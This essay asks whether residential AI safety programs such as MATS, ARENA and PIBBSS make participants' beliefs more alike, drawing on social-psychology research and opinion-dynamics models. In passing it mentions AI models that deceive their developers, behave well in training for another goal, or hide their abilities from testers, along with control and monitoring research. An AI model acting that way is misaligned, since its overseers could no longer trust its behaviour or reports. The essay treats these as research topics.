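# Do Residential Research Programs Make Participants Think Alike? Retreats, Bootcamps and Summer Schools in AI Safety and Science

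## What are residential research cohorts, and what would count as making beliefs more alike?

A residential research cohort is a group of people admitted to a program together who live and work in one place for a fixed period, from a weekend to several months. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, many researchers now start this way. One program, MATS, has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and MATS (2026) reports that about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. People who share an office, a kitchen and a set of teachers for three months might well come to share opinions. Whether they do, and whether that is bad for a research field, depends partly on what counts as sharing an opinion.

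### A month at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week machine learning course for people who want to do technical safety work. Its eighth run, held in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026, received 571 applications, and 26 people finished (ARENA, 2026). Applicants took a coding test and had an interview. Staff looked for technical aptitude and signs that a person would go into AI safety rather than general AI development. Twelve of the 26 held or were pursuing doctorates, and the cohort's expertise ranged from epidemiology to particle physics.

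A typical day at ARENA began with a lecture. Participants then worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. At the end of the day they filled in a two-minute form, and an algorithm used the answers to match people with the partners they worked with best. It is unclear whether it also matched people who already thought alike. Guest speakers came at least twice a week, from places such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA housed the cohort in a building at Canary Wharf, forty minutes from the office, and several participants thought that living nearer the office would have brought the group closer together.

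The shared office matters as much as the shared housing. ARENA works from the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and the call for its ninth run lists the safety organizations and other training programs that also work there (ARENA, 2026). Participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunch and dinner. When asked for their most valuable gain, they most often named technical skills, followed by personal connections, but one named "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". Any newcomer needs to know this, but learning it is also a first step toward thinking the same things are important.

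The syllabus reflects the staff's guess about which methods will matter. One week covers interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Others cover reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and tests of what models can and will do. One participant asked whether interpretability should take up less of the course, given shifting priorities in industry. The staff write that leading techniques can become obsolete within months.

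That instability is why the question matters here. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking their work. They have no agreed method for this. Some study the internal workings of models, some prove theorems about idealized agents, and some think the research cannot succeed in time and campaign for a halt to AI development. The organizers of AI Safety Camp, another training program, call it a field "still deconfusing its foundational questions". In a discipline with dependable tests, a newcomer who picks up a wrong idea from housemates will probably soon learn that it is wrong. Alignment researchers are corrected this way less often, since many of the failures they worry about concern systems more capable than today's. If most newcomers absorb the same wrong idea, there may be nobody left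 working on the alternative.

### From weekend retreats to three-month fellowships

Retreats are the shortest form, lasting a weekend or a few days, and they can be part of a longer program. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) runs the PIBBSS fellowship, which pairs researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and political theory with AI safety mentors for about three months. Its first winter fellowship opens and closes with multi-day retreats, and in between the fellows share an office and attend talks (PIBBSS, 2026).

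OAISI (2026), an AI safety group in Oxford, scheduled its fourth ARBOx bootcamp, a two-week course, for 28 June to 10 July 2026. It has lectures in the morning, pair programming in the afternoon and socials in the evening, with housing for people from outside the city. Participants follow a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus. The Iliad Intensive is the month-long course most similar to ARENA, but it has more mathematics and less coding. Its twenty day-long modules run from ten in the morning to six in the evening. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) lists autumn courses in London and Berkeley, and the September course includes an allowance for travel and housing.

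MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, is a mentored fellowship of ten to twelve weeks. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the twelve-week version work 40 hours a week on research, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and receive housing and weekday meals. Most also meet weekly with a research manager. About three quarters of fellows then stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, so many spend about a year in the program.

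The basic unit of MATS is the stream, which consists of one or more mentors, their fellows, and a shared research agenda. An agenda is a line of work with a problem, a favored method, and an account of why success would help. In Neel Nanda's stream, for example, fellows ask what stands between today's models and a safe outcome when AI reaches general human-level ability, pick the parts of that problem they can study with current models, and use whatever tool fits. Another stream, for people strong in both philosophy and mathematics, studies the conditions under which humans can justifiably trust an AI system. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100, so the ratio fell from more than four fellows per mentor to little more than one. This probably means more agendas per cohort, though fewer than the number of mentors suggests, because many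 mentors pool their projects and applicants in a single large stream.

AI Safety Camp is the exception among these programs because its participants work from home. This makes it a useful comparison for the residential programs, since participants share a project and a field without living together. Ellen (2025), in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, recalls that the third edition took place across rooms in a Spanish hotel and that the fourth moved online when COVID struck. AI Safety Camp (2025) announced more than two dozen team projects for its eleventh edition, as different as organizing nonviolent resistance to superintelligence and making automatic monitors of AI models more robust.

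The table gives the most recent dates for the four programs discussed most often below. The MATS dates come from MATS's *Autumn 2026* and the program's answers to applicants.

| Program | Latest run | Size | Living arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 28 September–4 December 2026, Berkeley and London; next cohort 19 January–10 April 2027 | 120 fellows planned for summer 2026 | Residential, with some remote places |
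| ARENA | 5 October–6 November 2026, London | About 30 | Residential |
| PIBBSS | November 2026–February 2027, Cape Town | About 20 | Residential |
| AI Safety Camp | January–April 2026, online | More than two dozen teams | Remote |

An in-person program need not be residential. LASR Labs, for example, runs a 13-week program at LISA that provides food, an office and a stipend of £11,000 for living expenses. Participants spend their days together but need not live in the same building.

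### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A visitor to a cohort at the end of its stay might get the impression that everyone there thinks the same. At least four different things could produce that impression.

*Homogenization* is a fall in the spread of beliefs or research choices within a stated population. The population needs stating because the spread can fall within a stream while rising across the cohort or the whole field.

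*Mean shift* is a change in a group's average view, whether or not the spread of views falls. Participants in ARENA's eighth run rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 out of 10 on average before the program and 8.7 by the end. The previous cohort's average had moved by only 0.4. These averages don't determine how widely the answers were spread. If ratings run from 1 to 10 and the average is *m*, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) cannot exceed √((10 − *m*)(*m* − 1)). That maximum drops from about 4.1 to about 3.2 as the average rises from 7.4 to 8.7, so there was less room for disagreement at the end, but the 26 participants could still have been further apart than when they arrived. The question was also about their careers, not directly about their beliefs about AI.

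*Group polarization* is a special case of mean shift: after discussion, a group's average moves further toward the side it already favored. The whole group may move together, whereas in everyday speech a polarized group has split into hostile camps. ARENA's participants began above the midpoint of the scale and moved further up, which fits this pattern. But they also had five weeks of teaching, career talks and practice at the work itself, so informal discussion can't account for the whole rise. The staff interpreted the rise as a result of participants testing their fit for the field, which is just as plausible.

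The last possibility is a *shared vocabulary without shared conclusions*. Members of a cohort may all leave talking about "threat models" (accounts of how a harm would come about) and "model organisms" (AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the misbehavior). Two of them may sound alike to an outsider and still disagree completely about whether the main threat is a deceptive AI or a reckless company. The shared vocabulary can even help them discuss that disagreement, since each now knows what the other is denying.

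It also matters what participants agree about. A cohort can converge on forecasts (such as the chance that AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2028), on which problems matter, on methods, or on the choice of agenda, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. A technical course is meant to teach participants similar methods. After the ARENA course, 16 of 26 participants rated their confidence in building a simple transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, at ten out of ten, and their agreement on how to build one is not a concern. Convergence on problems or forecasts is more worrying, because the teachers may be wrong about them.

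Choice of agenda needs particular care because it is only indirect evidence of what people believe. In the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS, the mentors of a defensive cybersecurity stream assign the project's direction, while a biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude and invites ideas from outside the listed themes. Two fellows on the same assigned project may both think something else is more important. They may have come for the mentor, or for the job that tends to follow.

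### Selection and influence

Even when members of a cohort really do agree, the program may not have changed anyone's mind. It may have admitted people who were already similar (*selection*) rather than made them similar (*influence*).

Selection is strong in all of these programs, mostly for sensible reasons. ARENA advertises in what its staff call relatively narrow channels, to reach people with some prior familiarity with AI safety, and then favors applicants likely to stay in the field. This selection partly explains the average of 7.4 on the first day. MATS sorts people more finely. Mentors set their own entry criteria, applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each person a single offer. Fellows in a stream on AI control (the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users) therefore probably all thought control was worthwhile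 before they met.

At AI Safety Camp, selection can make a team's beliefs alike without its members living together. In its call for project leads, AI Safety Camp (2025) lets each leader propose a topic and choose the team. A leader who wants to ban superintelligence will mostly recruit people who want the same, so the team may be very uniform.

To separate the two, a researcher would compare applicants with admitted participants on the first day, which shows selection, and then follow the participants to the end. The researcher would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, because AI moves fast enough that anyone's forecasts may shift over three months, with or without a residency. No published study appears to have done this for the spread of beliefs in an AI safety residency, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from other settings, which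 applies imperfectly.

Influence includes both good and bad ways of changing one's mind. A fellow may adopt a mentor's view after checking the argument, or out of deference, because they trust the mentor. MATS publicly responded to concerns about deference in 2023. Beliefs can also converge without anyone being persuaded by a reason. In a simple model where people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbors', the group can reach consensus.

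### How a field can stay varied while each cohort grows uniform

Suppose that every cohort does become more uniform. It still doesn't follow that the field does. For cohorts of equal size, a short identity connects the two:

**total variance = average within-cohort variance + variance of cohort averages**

Variance is the average squared difference from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation. The identity holds because each person's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two differences, the person's from the cohort's average and the cohort average's from the overall mean. Squaring that sum also produces a cross-term, but it adds up to zero across each cohort because members' differences from their own cohort's average sum to zero. If cohorts vary in size, the identity still holds as long as each cohort is weighted by its number of members.

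In this made-up example, each person in two cohorts of four gives a percentage chance that interpretability will be good enough by 2030 to catch a deceptive model.

| Situation | Cohort A | Cohort B | Average within-cohort variance | Variance of cohort averages | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Each cohort settles on its own view | 24, 24, 32, 32 | 68, 68, 76, 76 | 16 | 484 | 500 |
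| Both cohorts settle on the same view | 46, 46, 54, 54 | 46, 46, 54, 54 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

When each cohort settles on its own view, disagreement within each house nearly disappears, but the eight people together remain exactly as varied as when they arrived. The standard deviation across all eight falls from about 22 points to 4 when both cohorts settle on the same view. These two cases would look much the same to a resident of Cohort A, since everyone in the house is within eight points of everyone else in both, so someone would have to survey both houses to tell whether the field had narrowed.

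It therefore matters a great deal whether different programs move people toward the same beliefs. They might, because ARBOx teaches from ARENA's syllabus and several programs share the LISA office. Some ARENA alumni also later become MATS fellows, so one person can pass through two or three cohorts in a row. But Iliad's participants spend their month on different material, and PIBBSS seeks out ecologists and philosophers.

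The same arithmetic applies to streams within a single large cohort. The 120 fellows that MATS planned for in summer 2026 could disagree widely as a group even if the members of each stream agreed closely with their mentor. Research agendas can't be averaged, so their spread needs a different measure, such as the chance that two randomly chosen fellows work on different agendas.

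## Why would people who live and work together come to agree?

Living together can change people's opinions, but probably not by much on its own. Some universities assign first-year roommates almost at random, which removes most of the selection that makes AI safety cohorts hard to study. *College roommates influence each others political ideology*, a researcher's account of one such study in TheScienceBreaker, reports that students with a more conservative roommate tended to become a little more conservative over the year, and those with a more liberal roommate a little more liberal.

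Sciences Po, a French university, assigns new students to short-term groups before classes begin, again more or less at random. Zenou (2025) found that these groups narrowed political differences, and that friendship narrowed the gap between two students by 40 percent of its standard deviation. But friendship had no significant effect on pairs who began far apart. The students who converged were mostly similar already, and then joined the same political associations. Couples usually live together for far longer than any cohort, yet *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* found that partners' attitudes were similar from the start of the relationship and stayed about as similar over time.

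Several different things that happen when people live and work together could make them agree, so living together doesn't explain much by itself. Anyone who wanted to preserve disagreement would need to know which of these things was causing the agreement.

### Hearing the same arguments

Suppose ten fellows arrive at a residency mildly in favor of working on AI control. Each knows two arguments for it that none of the others has heard, and all ten know the same single argument against it. After a few weeks of talking over dinner, everyone may know twenty arguments for it and still only one against. They will probably become more enthusiastic, though none of them has reasoned badly.

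Under the persuasive-arguments theory of group polarization, discussion pushes a group's members further in the direction they already lean because the group holds more arguments on that side. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2000) describes the cause as a limited "argument pool". Long hours together add to this pool by bringing out arguments, including awkward ones, that would never surface in a one-hour seminar. But a fellow who has moved to Berkeley for twelve weeks also sees less of the friends and former colleagues who would have supplied different arguments. People who arrive as strangers may be the most open to influence, since at one startup bootcamp neighboring teams affected only teams whose members had few prior ties there.

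If people come to agree because of the arguments they hear, a good new argument should shift their views even when an outsider delivers it, and people who have already heard most of the arguments should hardly shift. Sunstein reports something similar from experiments on opposed subgroups, which moved toward each other most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom is, and least on familiar public questions, such as capital punishment.

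### Comparing oneself with the house

The main rival explanation is social comparison, the theory that people want to hold the kind of position their group admires but can't tell what that is until they know where the others stand. A participant who worried about AI more than any of her friends at home may find that she is about average in the house. If her housemates see worry as a sign of seriousness, she may become more worried to regain her standing, without having heard any new arguments. Living together makes it easy to learn everyone's position and leaves participants with almost no other group to compare themselves with.

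One way to isolate the effect of comparison is to show people each other's positions and forbid discussion. In a 1967 experiment that Sunstein cites, this produced about half the shift that discussion did. But the positions are also evidence, as Sunstein points out. Learning that nine intelligent people are worried is some reason to worry.

Evenly split groups provide a better test. Social comparison predicts that the two camps will move apart, because members try to represent their own side well. Exchanging arguments should bring them together, because each camp hears things it didn't know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was much smaller.

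That is good evidence for the persuasive-arguments theory, but it doesn't rule out social comparison. Sunstein also cites an experiment on giving up money for the sake of fairness that found support for social influence and none for persuasive arguments. He judges that both explanations have support, relying partly on a 1986 review by the psychologist Daniel Isenberg. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cites the same review when it describes the two theories as having "stood the test of time". Both processes probably operate in any real house. An organizer could estimate how much each contributes by showing some fellows only the cohort's average answer and others only its arguments.

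### Going along in public

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people will give a plainly wrong answer to avoid standing alone against a group. Each subject had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing several confederates of the experimenter agree on a wrong answer. People normally erred less than 1 percent of the time, but they erred 36.8 percent of the time when the group answered wrongly. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern as part of a study of 210 people and found an error rate of 33 percent. Paying for correct answers reduced the rate to 25 percent. On political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, 38 percent of answers conformed to the group's.

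Someone who goes along in public hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Psychologists call purely public agreement *compliance* and a real change of belief *acceptance*. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which conformity was 43 percent when subjects answered aloud and 12.5 percent when they answered privately. Most of the effect was therefore compliance, although the private figure was still well above the 1 percent error rate of people under no pressure. A program could make the same comparison by asking a question in a meeting and then on an anonymous form. If there is far more disagreement on the forms, pressure is the likely reason.

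Living together makes disagreement riskier. A fellow who argues with a housemate at dinner will see that housemate at breakfast, and the mentor who hears the fellow's doubts may later have a say in whether the fellow gets a funded extension or a job. Belonging to the same group also encourages people to agree in public. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, psychology students conformed far more in public when they thought the majority were also psychology students rather than students of ancient history. Their private answers hardly differed between the two cases. Long days may also increase conformity, since *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* links it to tiredness, though in a different setting.

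This kind of pressure is also easy to weaken. When one other person in Asch's experiment gave the right answer, errors fell by three quarters. A single open skeptic in a cohort might therefore do a lot to reduce conformity, even if nobody ends up agreeing with the skeptic.

Forecasting the behavior of future AI systems is harder than judging lines, however. Franzen and Mader review a small experiment in which rewards for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. People look to others more when they badly want to be right and can't work out the answer themselves, as is the case for most newcomers to alignment.

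### Trusting people who seem to know

Relying on other people's judgment is often sensible. A newcomer who can't judge whether interpretability will work on much larger models should ask someone who has spent five years on it. But it can mislead people when they count the same judgment several times, as in the informational cascades Sunstein describes. A is worried about something. B has no firm view and follows A, then C follows A and B. When D decides, three people appear to agree, but only A has assessed the question.

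In a residency, A is likely to be a mentor or the most confident person at the table. Sunstein notes that people with extreme positions tend to hold them more confidently. Fellows also have fewer outside experts around them whose disagreement would show that the question is still open. After weeks of conversation, it also becomes hard to remember who thought of what.

An anonymous form won't detect deference, because someone who defers to a mentor still holds the view sincerely. Asking for reasons might detect it, since a fellow who has absorbed an argument can usually respond to an objection they haven't met before, while one who has deferred will have little to add beyond the mentor's name. If a fellow's view changed as soon as the mentor's did, that would also suggest deference. A cleaner test would be to give every fellow the same argument, but tell half of them that it came from a famous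 researcher and the rest that it came from an unknown student.

### Learning to talk alike

Cohorts also develop shared terms, and repeating them may make members' views more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The experiment tested arguments, not vocabulary, but a term such as "deceptive alignment" (a model behaving well in training because this serves some other goal) already contains much of an argument. Someone living with thirty colleagues has many more occasions to repeat it.

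Shared terms also influence which questions people ask. A cohort that often discusses whether models will deceive their developers may have detailed opinions about that but hardly any about whether developers will deceive the public. To find out whether fellows share beliefs as well as terms, an interviewer could avoid the terms and ask for a concrete prediction, such as the chance that testers will catch a particular company's next model hiding its abilities. If their answers differ widely, the fellows have mainly come to use the same words.

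### What keeps people apart

Exposure to unfamiliar views can make a cohort's opinions more alike or less alike. It tends to bring opinions closer when members disagree at the start, as it did with the 455 undergraduates. If members already agree, a persuasive argument they hadn't expected may win over only some of them and so increase disagreement. PIBBSS recruits ecologists and philosophers, so its cohorts start with a wide range of views, but that range may not last.

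*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports an experiment with 89 sociology students in Groningen and 617 exchanges of opinion. On average, the larger the initial gap between two people, the further the student moved toward the other person's opinion. So participants' irritation with each other, or with views they find absurd, probably won't keep a cohort's opinions diverse.

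Specialization is a more promising protection, because cascades occur only when people have little information of their own. After two months on separate projects, each fellow knows things the others can't easily overrule. These fellows should therefore be less prone to cascades than an ARENA cohort, whose members work through the same exercises in the same week. The protection may be narrow, though, because specialists can become more willing to defer on everything outside their specialty.

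The wish to stand out also does not necessarily make a group's views more varied. Sunstein suggests that people want to be different from others "in a desirable way", and if the whole house admires boldness, everyone may try to be slightly bolder than average. The average then becomes bolder, but the spread need not grow. The wish to do original research has a better chance of producing variety, since a fellow who wants a first publication has good reason to choose a problem nobody else in the house is studying, though that fellow may still share all the housemates' forecasts.

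### Two models of averaging

Simple mathematical models give some idea of how these forces add up. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

**xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)**

Here xᵢ(k) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight *i* gives to *j*'s opinion. No weight is negative, and each person's weights, including the one on their own opinion, add up to 1. DeGroot meant the model as a way for a panel of experts to combine their probability estimates. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces a simpler version to the psychologist French, who wanted to measure social power.

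One of their examples has three people. The outer two talk only to the one in the middle, and everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each opinion they hear. The group ends in complete agreement. The middle person's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the result and the others' for 2/7 each, and this difference comes only from who talks to whom. If they begin at 10, 20 and 60 percent, with the middle person at 20, they all finish near 29 percent.

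Groups in DeGroot's model usually reach consensus, and they always do if everyone gives some weight to their own current opinion and at least one person influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. *Why continuous discussion can promote the consensus of opinions?* simulated a group of 34 people and found that their differences had almost disappeared after 50 rounds. Real groups often still disagree after talking for longer than that.

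The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen dealt with this by letting people keep some weight on the view they started with:

**xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)**

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is person *i*'s susceptibility to influence. At 1 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at 0 they never change their initial opinion. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) attributes disagreement in DeGroot's model mainly to a lack of communication, whereas in the Friedkin-Johnsen model it is more likely to come from attachment to initial opinions. Members of a residential cohort communicate constantly, so the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the more useful of the two here.

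The model also fits some real discussions well. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked 80 people in 23 small groups to plan food for a voyage from California to Hawaii, dividing the calories among carbohydrates, protein and fat. They measured how much influence members had on one another, so they didn't have to adjust the model's weights to fit the results. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with people's final positions and 0.829 with their changes of position. Even a poor model would have predicted the broad pattern of final positions, because the rules required carbohydrates to supply at least 45 percent of calories and capped the other two at 35. The correlation with changes of position is a better test, and it is still strong. But these were single conversations about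 a diet, and they didn't affect anyone's career.

### Five participants and two mentors

Suppose five participants put the risk of some AI disaster at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 percent. Their average is 30 percent, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. They attend a residency together with a mentor whose view never changes. Each participant's final view is 0.5 times their starting view, plus 0.3 times the group's final average, plus 0.2 times the mentor's view. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen model in which every participant has a susceptibility of 0.5.

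If the mentor says 70 percent, the group's final average *m* satisfies *m* = 0.5 × 30 + 0.3*m* + 0.2 × 70. So 0.7*m* = 29, and *m* is about 41 percent. An identical cohort whose mentor says 10 percent ends at about 24 percent.

| Participant | Start | Final view, mentor at 70% | Final view, mentor at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 28.9 | 11.8 |
| B | 10 | 31.4 | 14.3 |
| C | 20 | 36.4 | 19.3 |
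| D | 40 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| E | 75 | 63.9 | 46.8 |
| **Average** | 30 | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| **Standard deviation** | 25.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The standard deviation halves in both houses regardless of the mentors. The mentor and the group average add the same amount to everyone's view, so the remaining differences are half the original ones. A cohort with no mentor whose members gave the mentor's weight to one another would narrow just as much, but its views would centre on 30 percent. The mentor changes where the cohort ends up, and has more influence than the weight of 0.2 suggests because participants also pass the mentor's view on to one another. This raises its total weight to 2/7, or about 29 percent.

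Across the two cohorts together, variance falls from 650 to about 236. Disagreement within each house accounts for 162.5 of the remaining variance, and the other 73 or so comes from a difference between the houses that didn't exist when the participants arrived. Sunstein writes that groups that begin close together can move apart in this way if their members talk only among themselves, and like-minded groups in two Colorado cities did move apart after separate political discussions.

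The result so far depends heavily on the assumption that people stay attached to the opinion they arrived with. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version in which each discussion starts from the opinions the last one produced, which seems closer to three months in a shared house. If the two cohorts repeat the process this way, disagreement within each house halves every time, while the averages move toward 70 and 10. After six discussions each house is practically unanimous, but the total variance is about 677, slightly more than at the start. If both mentors had said 70, almost no disagreement would be left within or between the houses.

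### When agreement is learning

The models leave out much of how people behave. Their weights are usually fixed, though people often stop listening to someone who keeps being wrong. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, point out that most models also assume everyone behaves identically. Averaging can't take anyone beyond the range of the starting views and the mentor's, but the Macmillan chapter reports that groups sometimes make decisions more extreme than any member's initial position.

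The averaging model's biggest omission is evidence and reasons. The participant at 75 percent pulls the others upward by the same amount whether she has run a careful experiment or just has a bad feeling. In another experiment, Friedkin and colleagues gave 104 people, in 30 groups, a budgeting problem with a single correct answer, and 34.6 percent of them got it wrong on their own. After discussion, 27 groups reached consensus, all on the correct answer. If members had simply averaged their answers, groups with a mistaken member would have ended somewhere between right and wrong. Evidently the people who had the right answer could show the others why it was right, and the resulting agreement was no cause for regret.

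Evidence can produce agreement without any social influence. Suppose the same five participants never speak to each other, but each reads a result that is fifty times more likely if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person should multiply their odds by fifty. Their estimates become roughly 72, 85, 93, 97 and 99 percent, and the standard deviation falls from 25 points to about 10. That is a bigger fall than in either of the two houses, so anyone who measured only the spread would conclude that the evidence had homogenized the participants more than the residency did.

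This is why a fall in spread alone can't count against a program. People who change their minds because of good arguments are behaving rationally, as Sunstein also says, although they can still go wrong if they never hear the arguments on the other side. Comparing cohorts helps tell these cases apart. In the example with two mentors, both houses began at an average of 30 percent and then moved in opposite directions, so at least one moved away from the best estimate of the risk, whatever that is.

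## What happens to opinions when groups discuss?

In an early study of group polarization, discussion moved students further in the direction they already leaned. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni recruited 140 male secondary-school students in 1969 and had them rate statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans. Each student gave his own rating, then discussed the statement in a small group until the group agreed on an answer. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students' own ratings of de Gaulle averaged 0.90 and the groups' answers averaged 1.18. For Americans, the averages were −0.61 and −1.09.

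These shifts were small, about 5 and 8 percent of the scale's length. But they persisted when the students later gave individual ratings again, according to *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude's 1973 review of the first ten studies.

A group's average can become more extreme without any member becoming more extreme. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2. If the dissenter moves to 0 and the others don't change, the average rises from 1.5 to 2. The standard deviation also falls, from 2.5 to about 1.9, so one person's change of mind produces both polarization and homogenization. Lamm and colleagues thought this explained much of the early evidence. It couldn't explain all of the evidence, because David Myers and George Bishop had found that individuals also became more extreme on questions where opinion already leaned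 clearly one way. In their groups, 76 percent of the arguments favored the side the group already leaned toward.

Lamm and colleagues concluded that discussion makes groups more extreme only when most members start on the same side. In most AI safety cohorts, most members probably start out agreeing about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they may not agree about what to do about it.

### Two cities in Colorado

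Sunstein later studied like-minded groups with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, who research decision-making. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes their experiment with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and right-leaning Colorado Springs. They screened people to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, then formed ten groups of about six, each from a single city. The groups discussed three issues: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after talking for about fifteen minutes and trying to agree on a verdict.

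Boulder's groups became more liberal on average on all three issues and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative, so the two cities' views moved apart. The shift was clearest on the climate treaty, which many people from Colorado Springs had been roughly neutral about and ended up firmly against. Views within groups also became less varied. Much the same happened to the two imaginary houses with different mentors, but the Colorado groups had no mentors.

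People gave their final views anonymously, so they probably weren't just going along in public. Trying to reach a verdict may have pushed their views together, but groups can move apart without trying to reach one. In another experiment that Lamm and colleagues review, Myers and Bishop sorted people into more and less prejudiced groups and had them discuss race relations, with no need to agree. On a scale from −9 to +9, the less prejudiced groups' scores rose from 2.94 to 3.41, while the more prejudiced groups' scores fell to −3.01.

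The Colorado experiment is small, and none of its groups included people from both cities, so it can't show what the same people would have done in a different kind of group. The best evidence on that comes from a much larger set of discussions.

### Thousands of discussions with hardly any narrowing

A Deliberative Poll brings together a random sample of the public, usually for a long weekend, and randomly assigns them to small groups. Participants receive briefing papers with arguments on each side, discuss the issues with a moderator present, and question experts who disagree with one another. They do not vote or have to reach agreement, but they give their views in confidential questionnaires before and after the event.

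In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analyzed 21 of these polls, which involved 5,736 people in 372 groups. They counted each group's discussion of each issue separately, giving 2,601 cases, and put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of opinion fell in 59.5 percent of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. For comparison, they give the hypothetical example of a group of 20 with a standard deviation of 0.245. If one person at each end of the group moves 0.1 toward the middle and nobody else moves, the standard deviation falls to 0.230, a larger drop than the average in the polls.

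Groups polarized, moving further toward the side they already favored, in 45.4 percent of cases, slightly less often than they moved the other way. The average movement was 0.022 toward the neutral midpoint. Random error in the first questionnaire may explain some of this, because a group that scores on one side of the midpoint partly by chance will tend to score closer to it later. Even so, the results show no general tendency toward extremes.

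People in the Deliberative Polls did change their minds. The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, a fifth of the scale, and the average group's mean moved by 0.092. Moscovici and Zavalloni's students moved no further than that, but they moved consistently away from neutral, unlike the Deliberative Poll groups. The polls produced plenty of mean shift but hardly any homogenization. Luskin and colleagues report that Sunstein and Hastie found homogenization and polarization mostly occurring together, whereas the correlation between them in the polls was only 0.358.

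The polls show that several days of discussion needn't make a group's opinions noticeably more uniform. Luskin and colleagues treat this as a sign that participants weighed the arguments on their merits, since social pressure should have made them more alike. But it is weak evidence for that, because random changes of answer would also leave the spread of opinions roughly unchanged, and people who weigh strong evidence well may end up closer together.

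### A weekend in Dallas

One later Deliberative Poll, America in One Room, was close to a residential cohort. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States traveled to Dallas for a long weekend. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout so that they could get to know one another. Another 844 voters answered much the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 47 policy proposals, 26 of which sharply divided Republicans from Democrats at the start.

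The parties moved much closer on immigration. Participants rated a proposal to admit fewer refugees from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The Republican average fell from 7.05 to 4.72 and the Democratic average from 3.30 to 2.39, so the gap shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. If the parties were equal in size, the variance due to the difference between them fell by about three fifths. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

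But the Democrats had opposed the proposal to begin with, and they opposed it more strongly afterwards. The gap closed because the Republicans moved further in the same direction, toward admitting refugees. The gap alone doesn't show this, because it would also have closed if the two parties had met halfway. An AI safety program could have a similar result if newcomers who doubted the risks moved a long way toward the staff's view and newcomers who already shared it came to hold it a little more strongly.

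Discussion didn't narrow the gap between the parties on every issue. On the Green New Deal, it was 4.59 points before the weekend and 4.98 afterwards. These figures compare the parties' averages, so they don't show whether the 13 people in a given room became more alike.

### Why the voters didn't polarize

James Fishkin, who invented Deliberative Polls, co-authored both studies of them, and Sunstein had written about polarization for years before he helped run the Colorado experiment. Each team chose conditions in which its theory ought to hold, so both results could be right, but the studies differ in many ways at once.

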